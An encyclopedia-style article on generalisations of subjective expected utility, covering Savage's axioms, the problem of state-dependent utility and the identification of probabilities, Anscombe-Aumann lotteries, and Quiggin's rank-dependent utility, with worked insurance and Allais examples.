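# Rank-dependent, Choquet and state-dependent utility: generalisations of subjective expected utility

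## Acts, states and subjective expected utility, 1954 to 1963

Subjective expected utility (SEU) is the standard theory of choice for a person who does not know which outcome an action will bring. The person assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and a numerical utility to each outcome. The theory ranks actions by their average utility, weighted by the probabilities. Economists and Bayesian statisticians treat it mainly as a standard of consistent choice, and sometimes as a rough description of behaviour. Several later theories generalise it. Rank-dependent and Choquet models allow weights that need not add up as probabilities do. State-dependent models let the utility of an outcome vary with the circumstances in which it occurs.

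The American statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. Bruno de Finetti had already treated probability in terms of personal betting, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utility from choices among lotteries with known chances. Savage joined the two ideas, and the later generalisations mostly start from his vocabulary and axioms.

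### Acts and states

Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Exactly one state is true, and the person does not know which. An event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg of unknown quality. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in both states.

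Health insurance is an even smaller example. The two states are "well" and "ill", and the outcomes are the sums of money, in thousands, that the person has left to spend. Going without insurance is the act that gives 100 if well and 36 if ill. Full cover at a premium of 16 gives 84 in both states. An act that gives the same outcome in every state, as this one does, is called a constant act.

Write f ≽ g when the person likes act f at least as much as act g, and f ≻ g when the person strictly prefers f. Savage wanted preference to show itself in decisions between acts and not in answers to introspective questions. Constant acts extend the relation to outcomes: x is better than y if the person prefers having x whatever happens to having y whatever happens. His first axiom, P1, is that ≽ is complete (the person can compare any two acts) and transitive. SEU then evaluates an act f by

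SEU(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, p is one probability on the states and u is one utility function on the outcomes. Take p(ill) = 1/4 and u(x) = √x. Going without insurance has the value 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9, and full cover has the value √84, about 9.17, so this person insures. Since √81 = 9, the person would pay a premium of up to 19, although the average loss is only 16. The extra 3 comes from the curvature of u.

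### What Savage proved

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his seven axioms, there are a probability p and a utility u such that f ≽ g exactly when SEU(f) ≥ SEU(g), at least for acts with bounded utility. The probability is unique. The utility is unique up to scale and origin, which means that the only changes to u that preserve the ranking of acts are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, but levels of utility by themselves are not.

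Later work mostly disputes three of the axioms, P2, P3 and P4. P5 only excludes a person who is indifferent between all outcomes, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. P6, a richness condition, requires that whenever f ≻ g, the person can divide the world into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of either act on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged. No finite set of states meets this condition, so the theorem does not cover an example with only the states "well" and "ill", though such an example can illustrate the formula. Savage found P6 easier to accept than de Finetti's assumption that one can divide the world into any number of equally likely events, which would hold if the person were convinced that some coin was perfectly fair. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, replaced P6 with two weaker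 conditions, which some finite sets of states satisfy (n equally likely states, for instance), and obtained the same formula by a shorter proof.

Savage knew that people break the axioms. The main use he proposed for them was normative, "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as people use logic to catch contradictions in their beliefs.

### The sure-thing principle, P3 and P4

A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win. So he buys. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision found such ready acceptance, but he could not use it as an axiom in this form, because it refers to what the person would do on learning something, and learning has no place in a theory of states, outcomes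 and acts. P2, which now usually bears the name sure-thing principle, is his translation. If two acts agree outside an event E, the preference between them does not depend on what they share there. For any acts f, g, h and k,

(f on E; h elsewhere) ≽ (g on E; h elsewhere) exactly when (f on E; k elsewhere) ≽ (g on E; k elsewhere).

Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C will occur. One act gives 100 on A and 0 on B, and another gives 40 on both. P2 requires that a person who prefers the 40 when both acts give 0 on C also prefers it when both give 100 on C. In the SEU formula the term for C appears on both sides and cancels. With only two states and money as the outcome, P2 adds almost nothing to the assumption that people prefer more money, because two acts that agree in one state differ only in the amount they pay in the other. P2 becomes a substantial restriction with three events,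 and the choices Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 violate it there.

P3 concerns single outcomes. For every event E that the person does not regard as virtually impossible (Savage's term for a virtually impossible event is "null"),

(x on E; f elsewhere) ≽ (y on E; f elsewhere) exactly when x ≽ y.

Savage's postulate P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. Savage considered a person who, before a picnic, can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would reverse the preference on learning that the picnic will not be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, P3 fails. Savage replied that they are really acts. The proper outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and their ranking does not depend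 on where the picnic takes place.

The reply works, but the more of its circumstances an outcome includes, the harder it is to attach to other states. Savage's acts are arbitrary functions from states to outcomes, so they include one that provides the refreshing swim in the state where there is no water. This difficulty does not arise with money, at least for P3, because more money is better whether a person is well or ill.

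P4 makes it possible to read beliefs off bets. Savage imagined a person about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, who will win a dollar for naming an egg that turns out to be good. If the person names the brown one, Savage concluded that the brown egg is, for this person, the more probable to be good. The inference is safe only if the choice would have been the same for another prize. P4 is the assumption that it would. For any events A and B, and any outcomes with x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′,

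(x on A; y elsewhere) ≽ (x on B; y elsewhere) exactly when (x′ on A; y′ elsewhere) ≽ (x′ on B; y′ elsewhere).

Savage granted that someone might bet on one event when the prize is a penny and on another when it is a dollar, because a penny is not worth the trouble of thinking. He answered this objection by pretending that thinking takes no effort. A more serious objection is that the prize may be worth more in some states than in others.

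### Ranking outcomes alike and valuing them alike

P3 and P4 both bear on whether utility depends on the state, but to different degrees. State-independence is ordinal when outcomes have the same ranking in every state. It is cardinal when utility differences are also the same in every state, up to a scale factor for each state, which SEU interprets as part of the state's probability. Then, if the step from 20 to 100 is worth twice the step from 0 to 20 in one state, it is worth twice as much in every state.

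The utilities of money in two states can agree ordinally but not cardinally, so P3 can hold while P4 fails. Suppose a person is equally likely to be well or ill, and a treatment for the illness costs 20. When the person is ill, going from 0 to 20 adds 8 to utility and going from 20 to 100 adds only 1. When the person is well, the same increases add 3 and 6. P3 holds because the person prefers more money in both states. If a bet pays 20 when won and 0 otherwise, the person bets on ill, because 8 exceeds 3. If it pays 100 when won and 20 otherwise, the person bets on well, because 6 exceeds 1. P4 therefore fails, and the bets yield no consistent ranking of the two events by likelihood.

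Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drew the distinction in these terms, with health insurance among their examples. They credit the economist Edi Karni with the point that cardinal state-independence in Savage's system comes mainly from P4. For money outcomes, they proved that dropping P4 and keeping the other axioms leaves a rule in which each event makes its own additive contribution to the value of an act. Under this rule, if a person is equally willing to bet on disjoint events A and B when the prizes are x and y, the gain from having x instead of y is the same on A as on B. P4 requires the person to be equally willing whatever the prizes, so the contributions of A and B differ by at most a constant. P6 ensures that there are enough events for such pairs to link the whole state space.

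Even so, Savage found a gap in his own scheme. No one decides about the whole of life at once. In practice people isolate a "small world", and what they take for outcomes there are really uncertain acts in a larger one. His example is a man named Jones, who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible, and for whom the worth of the convertible depends on whether a long holiday in a warm place comes off. Savage supposed that preferences in the small world satisfy all seven axioms, and he compared the probability Q that they reveal with the person's probability P in the larger world. For an event B,

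Q(B) = P(B) × (average gain from the stake, given B) / (average gain from the stake overall).

The probabilities inferred from a person's bets match their beliefs only if the stake is worth the same to them, on average, whichever event occurs. Suppose P(ill) is 1/4 and any gain in money is worth twice as much to the person when ill as when well. Their bets then imply that P(ill) is 0.4. These bets still satisfy P4, because the factor of two is the same for every stake. Savage left this problem unresolved, and it was an early sign of how hard it is to identify probabilities from choice when utility depends on the state.

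### Lotteries as outcomes: Anscombe and Aumann

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much simpler derivation. They allowed a roulette wheel, whereas Savage had used no given probabilities. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe the central idea as using objective probabilities as a yardstick for subjective ones. An act now assigns to each state a lottery with known chances over final prizes. The state is settled first, as if by a horse race, and then the wheel decides the prize. In the insurance example, one such act gives 84 for certain if ill, and an even chance of 100 or 20 if well.

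Anscombe and Aumann used a roulette wheel with known chances to measure a person's subjective probabilities. Suppose the good prize is 100 and the bad prize is 0. The person's probability of being ill is the number p at which they are indifferent between an act that gives 100 if they are ill and 0 if they are well, and a spin of the wheel that gives 100 with chance p and 0 otherwise. Anscombe and Aumann assumed expected utility for the roulette lotteries, and again for lotteries whose prizes are acts. To connect the two levels, they added a monotonicity axiom and indifference to whether the wheel turns before or after the state is revealed.

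The version in general use, due essentially to Peter Fishburn in 1970, starts from one preference relation over acts. Its main axiom, independence, requires that if f ≽ g, then mixing both acts with the same third act, state by state and in the same proportion, preserves the preference. Its monotonicity axiom requires that f ≽ g whenever f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and at least one strict preference, these axioms yield the SEU formula with a unique p, and with u unique up to scale and origin, even when there are only two states.

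The theorem gives one utility function for all states, although monotonicity is only an ordinal condition and nothing like P4 appears in the list. Wakker and Zank explain that expected utility is linear in the chances, and two linear functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and origin. In the treatment example, when the person is well, the utility of 20 lies a third of the way from the utility of 0 to that of 100, so the person prefers an even chance of 100 or 0 to a certain 20. When the person is ill, it lies eight ninths of the way, and the person prefers the certain 20. The person ranks sums of money the same way in both states but ranks lotteries differently, so monotonicity fails. If the ranking of lotteries is the same in both states, the utility of each sum must lie at the same fraction of the way in both, which is cardinal agreement. The ordinal condition is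 enough here because it covers all lotteries, which are far more objects than P3 covers when the outcomes are plain sums of money.

This simplicity makes the approach less realistic, since the person must rank acts that no one will ever meet, such as one that pays out a win whichever horse comes in first. *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1997) kept the wheel for measurement but returned to acts with plain prizes as outcomes. Its derivation makes it easy to see the assumption that if a bet on one horse is as good as a chance p on the wheel, and a bet on another horse is as good as a chance q, then a bet that wins with either horse must be as good as a chance p + q.

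The first of the two assumptions that later work drops is that the weights are additive. In Savage's system, additivity comes from applying P2 to bets, which implies that if A is at least as likely as B, it remains so when an event that overlaps neither is added to both. Choquet expected utility replaces p with a capacity ν, which gives every event a weight. The weight never falls as the event grows, but ν(A or B) need not equal ν(A) + ν(B), even when A and B cannot both occur. The second assumption is that the same utility function applies in every state. State-dependent utility drops it and evaluates an act by Σ p(s) u_s(f(s)), with a separate function u_s for each state, so 84 when ill may be worth more or less than 84 when well.

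## Utility that varies with the state, 1961 to 2016

The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage that bets can be a poor guide to what a person believes. The economist Jacques Drèze, who had worked on the same difficulty since 1961, published the letter in a 1987 book of essays as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. It concerns Mr. Smith, whose wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either kill her or cure her. The philosopher Jean Baccelli retells the case in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) and makes Mr. Smith a surgeon, so that his wife has reason to want his opinion of her chances. Given a choice between winning 100 if she lives and winning 100 if she dies, he may well bet that she lives even if he thinks she is more likely to die, because money would be worth so little to him without her.

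Mr. Smith may prefer more money to less whatever happens and satisfy all of Savage's axioms. His bets then yield a precise but wrong probability. A different prize would hardly help, since he would enjoy almost anything he could win more if his wife were alive.

Savage answered as he had in the case of the picnic. He treated "100 and she is alive" and "100 and she is dead" as different outcomes, which a person need not think equally good. He saw his theory as a framework into which people fit their decision problems, so they may describe outcomes as finely as a problem needs and include any effect of the state. P3 and P4 then hold again. As in the picnic case, this approach requires an impossible act, here one that gives "100 and she is alive" in the state where she dies. Savage wrote back that the difficulties were serious, that he would live with them until something better came along,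 and that he could contemplate a wife who dies medically and yet returns to her husband in good health.

One can imagine such an act, but nobody can offer it to Mr. Smith, so he never makes the choices that would measure his belief. Baccelli further objects that if the modeller writes every influence of the state into the outcome, no one can violate P3 or P4, although Savage put them forward as postulates that a person's preferences might fail to meet. This approach would also rule out the ordinary models of insurance, in which economists assume that money has a different value in sickness and in health.

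### Four ways to grieve

Baccelli works out four ways in which Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death, only two of which violate an axiom. In each case, the utility of an amount x is x if she lives. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, so Baccelli also divides "she lives" and "she dies" into smaller events that Mr. Smith can bet on.

| Reaction | Utility of x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets imply |
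|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | ½x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4 in the same way as the person whose treatment cost 20. For a prize of 100, he prefers betting on an event of probability 1/10 in which his wife lives to betting on her death (expected utility 10 against 5). For a prize of 9, he prefers betting on her death (1.5 against 0.9).

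The ascetic husband would renounce the world, and any money he won would be a burden to him. His preferences satisfy P4 but violate P3. Baccelli therefore argues against using "ordinal" and "cardinal" for what P3 and P4 impose, since the words suggest that whoever satisfies P4 must also satisfy P3. The husband's utilities in the two cases agree cardinally, except that the scale factor is negative. Economists rarely worry about this when the outcome is money, and the two words do no harm as long as more money is better in every state.

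The devastated and the downhearted husband both satisfy all seven axioms. Savage's method assigns probability 0 to every null event, meaning one on which the person does not care what an act pays. A person may not care because the event seems impossible, which Baccelli calls cognitively null, or because nothing would matter if it happened, which he calls conatively null. The person's choices are the same in both cases. The downhearted husband is harder to detect because his bets look normal. He weights money by 1/2 if she lives and by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if she dies. Anyone who assumes that money is worth the same to him in both cases will rescale these weights and wrongly conclude that his probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

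### Why choices do not fix the probability

The downhearted husband is an instance of a general fact about the rule Σ p(s)u_s(f(s)). Take any other probability q that is positive on the same states as p, and define

w_s(x) = p(s)u_s(x) / q(s).

Then p(s)u_s(x) = q(s)w_s(x) for every state and outcome, so the two rules give every act the same value. A person with beliefs p and utilities u_s therefore makes the same choices as a person with beliefs q and utilities w_s, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

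Return to health insurance, and write (x, y) for the act that pays x if well and y if ill. Suppose the person's probabilities are 0.8 for well and 0.2 for ill, and that money is worth half as much in illness: u_well(x) = √x and u_ill(x) = ½√x. The value of (x, y) is

0.8√x + 0.2 × ½√y = 0.8√x + 0.1√y.

Another person, with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9 and the same utility 0.9√x in both states, values (x, y) at 8/9 × 0.9√x + 1/9 × 0.9√y, which is again 0.8√x + 0.1√y. Savage's formula for the small world also gives illness a probability of 1/9, since a gain is worth 0.5 in illness and 0.9 on average, and 0.2 × 0.5/0.9 = 1/9.

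The difference matters for explaining the person's choices. Suppose an insurer sells money for each state at a fair price, so that one unit payable if well costs 0.8 and one unit payable if ill costs 0.2. Spending slightly more on the healthy state adds value at a rate of 1/(2√x) per unit of money, and spending slightly more on illness adds it at a rate of 1/(4√y). The person does best when the two rates are equal, which means √y = ½√x, or y = x/4. The person therefore buys only a quarter as much money for illness as for health.

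Someone who starts with 100 if well and 36 if ill, as in the earlier example, holds an act worth 87.2 at these prices. Full cover would give 87.2 in both states, and the person turns it down, since its value is about 8.40 against 8.60 for staying uninsured. The person would even sell some of the 36 and move to about 102.6 if well and 25.6 if ill. An observer who assumes a common utility concludes that the person underestimates the risk, 1/9 instead of 1/5, and might want to send a leaflet. In fact the person has the risk exactly right and has little use for money in bed. (Whether illness lowers the worth of money or raises it is a question for field studies.)

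Savage proved that the probability is unique, but only among representations with one utility function for all states. When his axioms hold, such a representation exists, but it may not describe the person. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that choices restrict the probability only by requiring it to be positive wherever the person cares what happens.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example about currencies in 1990, which Baccelli retells. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and is equally willing to bet a dollar on or against an event A. Suppose also that a euro will be worth one dollar if A occurs and two dollars if it does not. The person's dollar bets give A a probability of 1/2. In euros, the person is indifferent between a bet of one euro against A and a bet of two euros on A, which gives A a probability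 of 1/3. Both sets of bets satisfy the axioms. Choosing between 1/2 and 1/3 requires knowing which currency, if either, has the same worth to the person whether or not A occurs, and the bets do not show this.

### Contributions without probabilities

One response is to stop looking for the probability and work with the products V_s = p(s)u_s. Wakker and Zank take this course, and for finitely many states the mathematics was ready. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem which, restated for acts with monetary outcomes, requires at least three states that are not null. A preference relation can then be represented by

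V(f) = Σ V_s(f(s)),

with every V_s continuous, and strictly increasing unless the state is null, exactly when four conditions hold. The relation is complete and transitive; it is continuous, so that small changes in the amounts never reverse a strict preference; more money in any state that is not null is strictly better; and the sure-thing principle holds. The representation is unique up to adding a constant to each V_s and multiplying all of them by one common positive number. Because the multiplier is common to all states, one can compare a gain in one state with a gain in another. In the example, the person is indifferent between (64, 64) and (81, 0), because the step from 64 to 81 when well adds 0.8 and the step from 0 to 64 when ill also adds 0.8. What the comparison does not supply is a way to divide the result into belief and value.

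With only two states, the sure-thing principle implies very little, so the theorem needs another condition in its place. The Thomsen condition is one that works: if (a, q) is as good as (b, p) and (b, r) is as good as (c, q), then (a, r) is as good as (c, p). Every sum V_well + V_ill satisfies it, because adding the two equalities cancels the terms for b and q.

Savage's states are infinite in number, so the value of an act cannot simply be written as a sum over states. An integral would need a measure on the states, and no probability is available to serve as one. The sure-thing principle and a preference for more money are not enough to solve the problem. Wakker and Zank construct a preference relation that satisfies both but ranks an act paying between 1 and 2 in every state below an act that pays nothing. They exclude such cases by requiring that acts whose payments differ very little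 in every state also differ very little in value. Any act with infinitely many payments then lies between two acts with finitely many payments, one slightly better in every state and one slightly worse, and its value is the limit as these two acts approach it. An integral is defined in the same way, but this construction needs no measure. Under a stronger continuity condition, Wakker and Zank can write the value as an integral of state-dependent utilities. The measure in that integral is only a mathematical convenience, since any other measure with the same null events would work equally well.

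Economists often assume constant risk aversion, which means that if an act is as good as a certain amount x, then adding the same sum to every payment makes it as good as x plus that sum. Wakker and Zank prove, as a consequence of their theorem, that within this additive model the assumption implies expected utility with the same utility function in every state, and that this function must be linear or exponential. A modeller who makes the assumption therefore also rules out state-dependent utility, perhaps without noticing.

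Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state. Without a prior, one can multiply each contribution V_s by that likelihood instead. Suppose a test comes out positive with chance 0.8 if the person is ill and 0.2 if well. After a positive test, the rule 0.8√x + 0.1√y becomes 0.16√x + 0.08√y. Someone who started with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) of being well and ill now has (1/2, 1/2), and money is still worth half as much to them in illness. Someone who started with (8/9, 1/9) and the same utility in both states now has (2/3, 1/3). Both now weight √x twice as heavily as √y, so their choices still match, and observing how a person's choices change with evidence does not reveal which probabilities they hold.

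Wakker and Zank conclude that the sure-thing principle, not the prior probability, is central to Bayesian updating. That is a strong claim, because their result also derives the likelihoods from the person's preferences before and after the evidence. They leave open when those likelihoods match the objective ones, where these exist. But the theorem proves that a person can respond consistently to evidence even when nobody can identify the person's prior. This may be enough for predicting insurance purchases, but it does not tell Mrs. Smith her chances, which is what she wants to know.

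### Asking about probabilities the person does not hold

Choices among acts do not give enough information about utility across states to divide V_s into p(s) and u_s. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, get the missing information from the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability over the states. Alongside the usual axioms for lotteries, they require these preferences to be consistent with the person's actual ones.

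An observer can ask the person in the example to suppose that illness is as likely as health. The person would then rank acts by 0.5√x + 0.25√y. Because the stipulated probabilities are equal, these weights show that an increase in √x in health is worth twice as much as the same increase in √y in illness. The person's actual choices weight the two states 8 to 1. Dividing 8 to 1 by 2 to 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, so the person's probabilities are 0.8 for health and 0.2 for illness.

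The arithmetic is correct, but the person's actual choices do not reveal the second ranking. To observe it in choices, one would have to get the person to believe that illness has probability one half, and know that they believe exactly this. New evidence cannot provide that knowledge because, like the test result, it changes the rival accounts together, so they still imply the same choices.

Karni and Schmeidler had proposed a related but more demanding method in a 1980 working paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. In it, a person ranks lotteries whose prizes include the state, such as an even chance of "well with 25" and "ill with 100". Such a lottery is hypothetical but not contradictory, unlike an act that leaves a person well in the state of being ill. If the person ranks these lotteries by expected utility, the ranking gives a utility for every pair of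 state and prize. The person in the example is indifferent between "well with 25" and "ill with 100", since √25 = ½√100, unless being ill is also unpleasant in itself. That unpleasantness would affect this ranking, although it never affects a choice among acts. Their 2016 article of the same title generalises the result. It assumes two preference relations, one on acts and one on state-prize lotteries, each satisfying the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and requires them to agree within each state. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for subjective expected utility over acts with a separate utility function for each state.

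The method also partly explains null events. Suppose a person does not care what an act pays in illness. If the person does care about the prize in lotteries over "ill with 0" and "ill with 100", they must assign illness probability 0. If they are indifferent there too, no prize would matter to them in illness, and the method cannot determine its probability. This is why it cannot find the devastated Mr. Smith's probability.

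Baccelli accepts the theorem and asks what a preference between state-prize lotteries means. Each lottery fixes a probability of illness. If two lotteries both set it at 0.2, and the person also believes it is 0.2, the ranking matches an ordinary choice between acts. If both set it at 0.5, the ranking describes what the person would choose with a different belief. If one sets it at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, the ranking describes no choice, since nobody chooses an act under one belief over an act under another. Karni and Schmeidler's method needs comparisons of this last kind. One can ask the person for them, and the answers may be sincere, but then it is unclear why one should not simply ask how likely the person thinks illness is.

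Duncan Luce and David Krantz in 1971, and Peter Fishburn in 1973, used preferences between acts conditional on different events. Suppose a person is indifferent between "100, given that I am ill" and "25, given that I am well", and also between "100 whatever happens" and "81, given that I am well". If 25, 81 and 100 have utilities of 5, 9 and 10 when the person is well, then 100 when ill has a utility of 5, and 100 whatever happens has a utility of 9. The latter must be an average of 10 and 5, weighted by the probabilities of being well and ill. Since 9 lies four fifths of the way from 5 to 10, the probability of being well is 0.8. The difficulty is again in the first comparison, because no one can choose "ill with 100" over "well with 25" unless they have some power over whether they fall ill. Some decisions do involve a choice between events. For example, a traveller who decides whether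 to drive or fly also decides which accidents are possible.

### Events the person can influence

Drèze started from people's power to influence which state occurs. In his example, someone wants to know an archer's beliefs about hitting a target. An archer offered 100 for a miss may miss on purpose. Economists call this moral hazard and usually try to exclude it when measuring beliefs, but Drèze used it to measure them.

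To see how this can work, suppose a person can hold the probability of illness at 0.2 by eating carefully, or let it rise to 0.4 by eating carelessly, and likes both diets equally. For every act, the person picks the diet that gives the higher expected utility. The observer sees choices among acts and never sees the diets. Let the observer now try to replace the true probabilities by others, multiplying every probability of being well by a and every probability of being ill by b, and dividing the utilities by the same numbers. If there were only the careful diet, the new probabilities would have to satisfy

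0.8a + 0.2b = 1,

and this has infinitely many solutions, among them a = 10/9 and b = 5/9, which turn 0.8 and 0.2 into the familiar 8/9 and 1/9. The careless diet adds a second equation, 0.6a + 0.4b = 1. Both hold only if a = b = 1, so the true probabilities are the only ones left.

This information appears in the data as a jump in the rate at which the person will give up money in one state for money in the other. The jump occurs exactly at the acts that are equally good in both states, because the person eats carefully when the act is better in health and carelessly when it is better in illness. Here these are the acts that pay four times as much in illness as in health. Such acts, now known as essentially constant acts, fix a common scale of utility across states. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, traces this idea to Drèze and Karni, among others.

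Baccelli proves the general version. It is enough that the set of probability distributions over states that the person can bring about is finite, gives every state a positive chance, and contains as many linearly independent distributions as there are states. The proof also assumes that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the act that leads to it, and that every way of influencing the states takes the same effort, which is a strong assumption for diets. Karni's approach allows some actions to take more effort than others, but the observer must be able to see the actions. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, therefore argues that influence over events is not generally enough to recover beliefs. The method also cannot be applied to people who have no influence over the event, such as a husband in a hospital waiting room.

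Influence therefore adds no new kind of data, only an assumption about why the choices look as they do, and that assumption may be false. The same choices could come from an optimist who has no influence, considers both 0.2 and 0.4 possible probabilities of illness, and judges each act by whichever is more favourable to it. Baccelli saw that the two equations apply wherever the two probabilities come from. They also give a = b = 1 for a pessimist, who judges each act by the less favourable probability. The pessimist's rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The argument extends to Choquet expected utility, which also weights a state differently in different acts.

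This overturned a common view that all theories of choice under uncertainty are equally exposed to the problem, and Baccelli's own earlier conclusion that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Subjective expected utility is the most exposed, because it uses the same probability for every act. The solution assumes that utility varies with the state but not with the act. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) treats dependence on the act as a separate, neglected dimension. If utility can vary with the act, the rival probabilities return, act by act. Even if it cannot, a capacity or a set of probabilities inferred from choices may reflect a person's dislike of uncertainty as much as their beliefs.

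## Weights that depend on rank, with known probabilities, 1953 to 1987

When the chances are known, as they are on a roulette wheel, an observer need not infer a person's beliefs from bets. The observer can test directly whether the person weights outcomes by their probabilities. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which most people do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the usual version, in which the prizes are millions of dollars. One can present it as a draw from 100 equally likely tickets:

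| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1m | 1m | 1m |
| B | 0 | 5m | 1m |
| C | 1m | 1m | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5m | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. Under expected utility, A ≻ B means that u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0), or

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

D ≻ C means that 0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), or

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

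No utility function u satisfies both inequalities. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of options differ only on tickets 12 to 100, where A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

One defence of expected utility describes the outcomes in more detail. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, so the outcome is "0 and regret", which may be worse than 0 alone. Savage treated the picnic in the same way, and the same two problems follow. The axioms rule out almost nothing, and the person must rank impossible acts.

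### Why transforming each probability separately fails

A different response keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the weights. Bernoulli had replaced sums of money with their utilities in the eighteenth century, and it seems natural to transform probabilities in a similar way, valuing an act by Σ φ(p_i)u(x_i), where φ is increasing, φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. Several psychologists used this rule, and the economist Jagdish Handa proposed a version in 1977.

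If φ(p) = p² and utility equals the amount of money, an even chance of 100 or 99 scores 1/4 × 100 + 1/4 × 99 = 49.75, while a sure 99 scores 99. The rule therefore ranks the sure 99 above an act that never pays less and pays more half the time. This violates dominance, which requires that improving an act's outcomes, or shifting probability towards the better ones, never makes the act worse.

*Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) shows that the trouble arises when equal payments merge. As the 100 is lowered towards 99, the score falls smoothly towards 49.5, but when the two payments become equal they merge into one outcome with probability 1, and the score jumps to 99. The opposite error occurs when φ overweights small probabilities. With φ(p) = √p, an even chance of 100 or 99 scores about 140.7, while a sure 100 scores only 100. Every increasing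 φ except φ(p) = p has this problem, because it gives some pair of probabilities a different total weight when they merge. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory of 1979 used similar weights, assumed that people remove dominated options before they evaluate the rest.

### Quiggin's repair

The *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out Handa's error but published only one, by Peter Fishburn. John Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra, wrote one of the unpublished comments, as he recounts in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (2022). While trying to correct Handa's model, Quiggin arrived at the rule that economists now call rank-dependent utility, which he presented in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982).

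Quiggin's example is a person whose normal income is equally likely to be any amount between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00. The person also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays a million a year. An income of exactly $20,439.72 is as unlikely as the million, yet it seems reasonable to give the million more weight because it is an extreme outcome. An outcome's weight should therefore depend on its rank as well as its probability.

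Number the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to x_n, and apply φ to the probability of getting an outcome or anything better. The decision weight of x_i is the amount by which including x_i raises the transformed probability:

RDU = Σ [φ(p₁ + … + p_i) − φ(p₁ + … + p_{i−1})] u(x_i).

The weights always add up to φ(1) = 1. In the example, 100 gets the weight φ(1/2) = 1/4 and 99 gets the remaining 3/4, so the act is worth 99.25, slightly more than a sure 99. When φ(p) = p², the value is the average of the worse of two independent draws, and here both draws are 100 a quarter of the time. One can instead transform the probability of an outcome or anything worse, and Wakker shows that the function ψ(p) = 1 − φ(1 − p) then yields the same choices.

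To see that dominance holds in general, build the value up from the worst outcome:

RDU = u(x_n) + Σ φ(probability of x_i or better) × (u(x_i) − u(x_{i+1})),

where the sum runs over all outcomes except the worst. In the example this is 99 + 1/4 × 1. Now suppose one act gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level of outcome. List the outcomes of both acts together, so that the steps in utility are the same for both. Since φ is increasing, each step counts at least as much in the better act, and its total cannot be lower.

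### The Allais choices again

Let φ(p) = p², u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.5. Then

- A = 1;
- B = 0.1² × 1.5 + (0.99² − 0.1²) × 1 = 0.015 + 0.9701 = 0.9851;
- C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121;
- D = 0.1² × 1.5 = 0.015.

So A ranks above B and D above C, which matches most people's choices. Expected utility with the same u also ranks D above C, but it gives B a value of 1.04 and ranks it above A.

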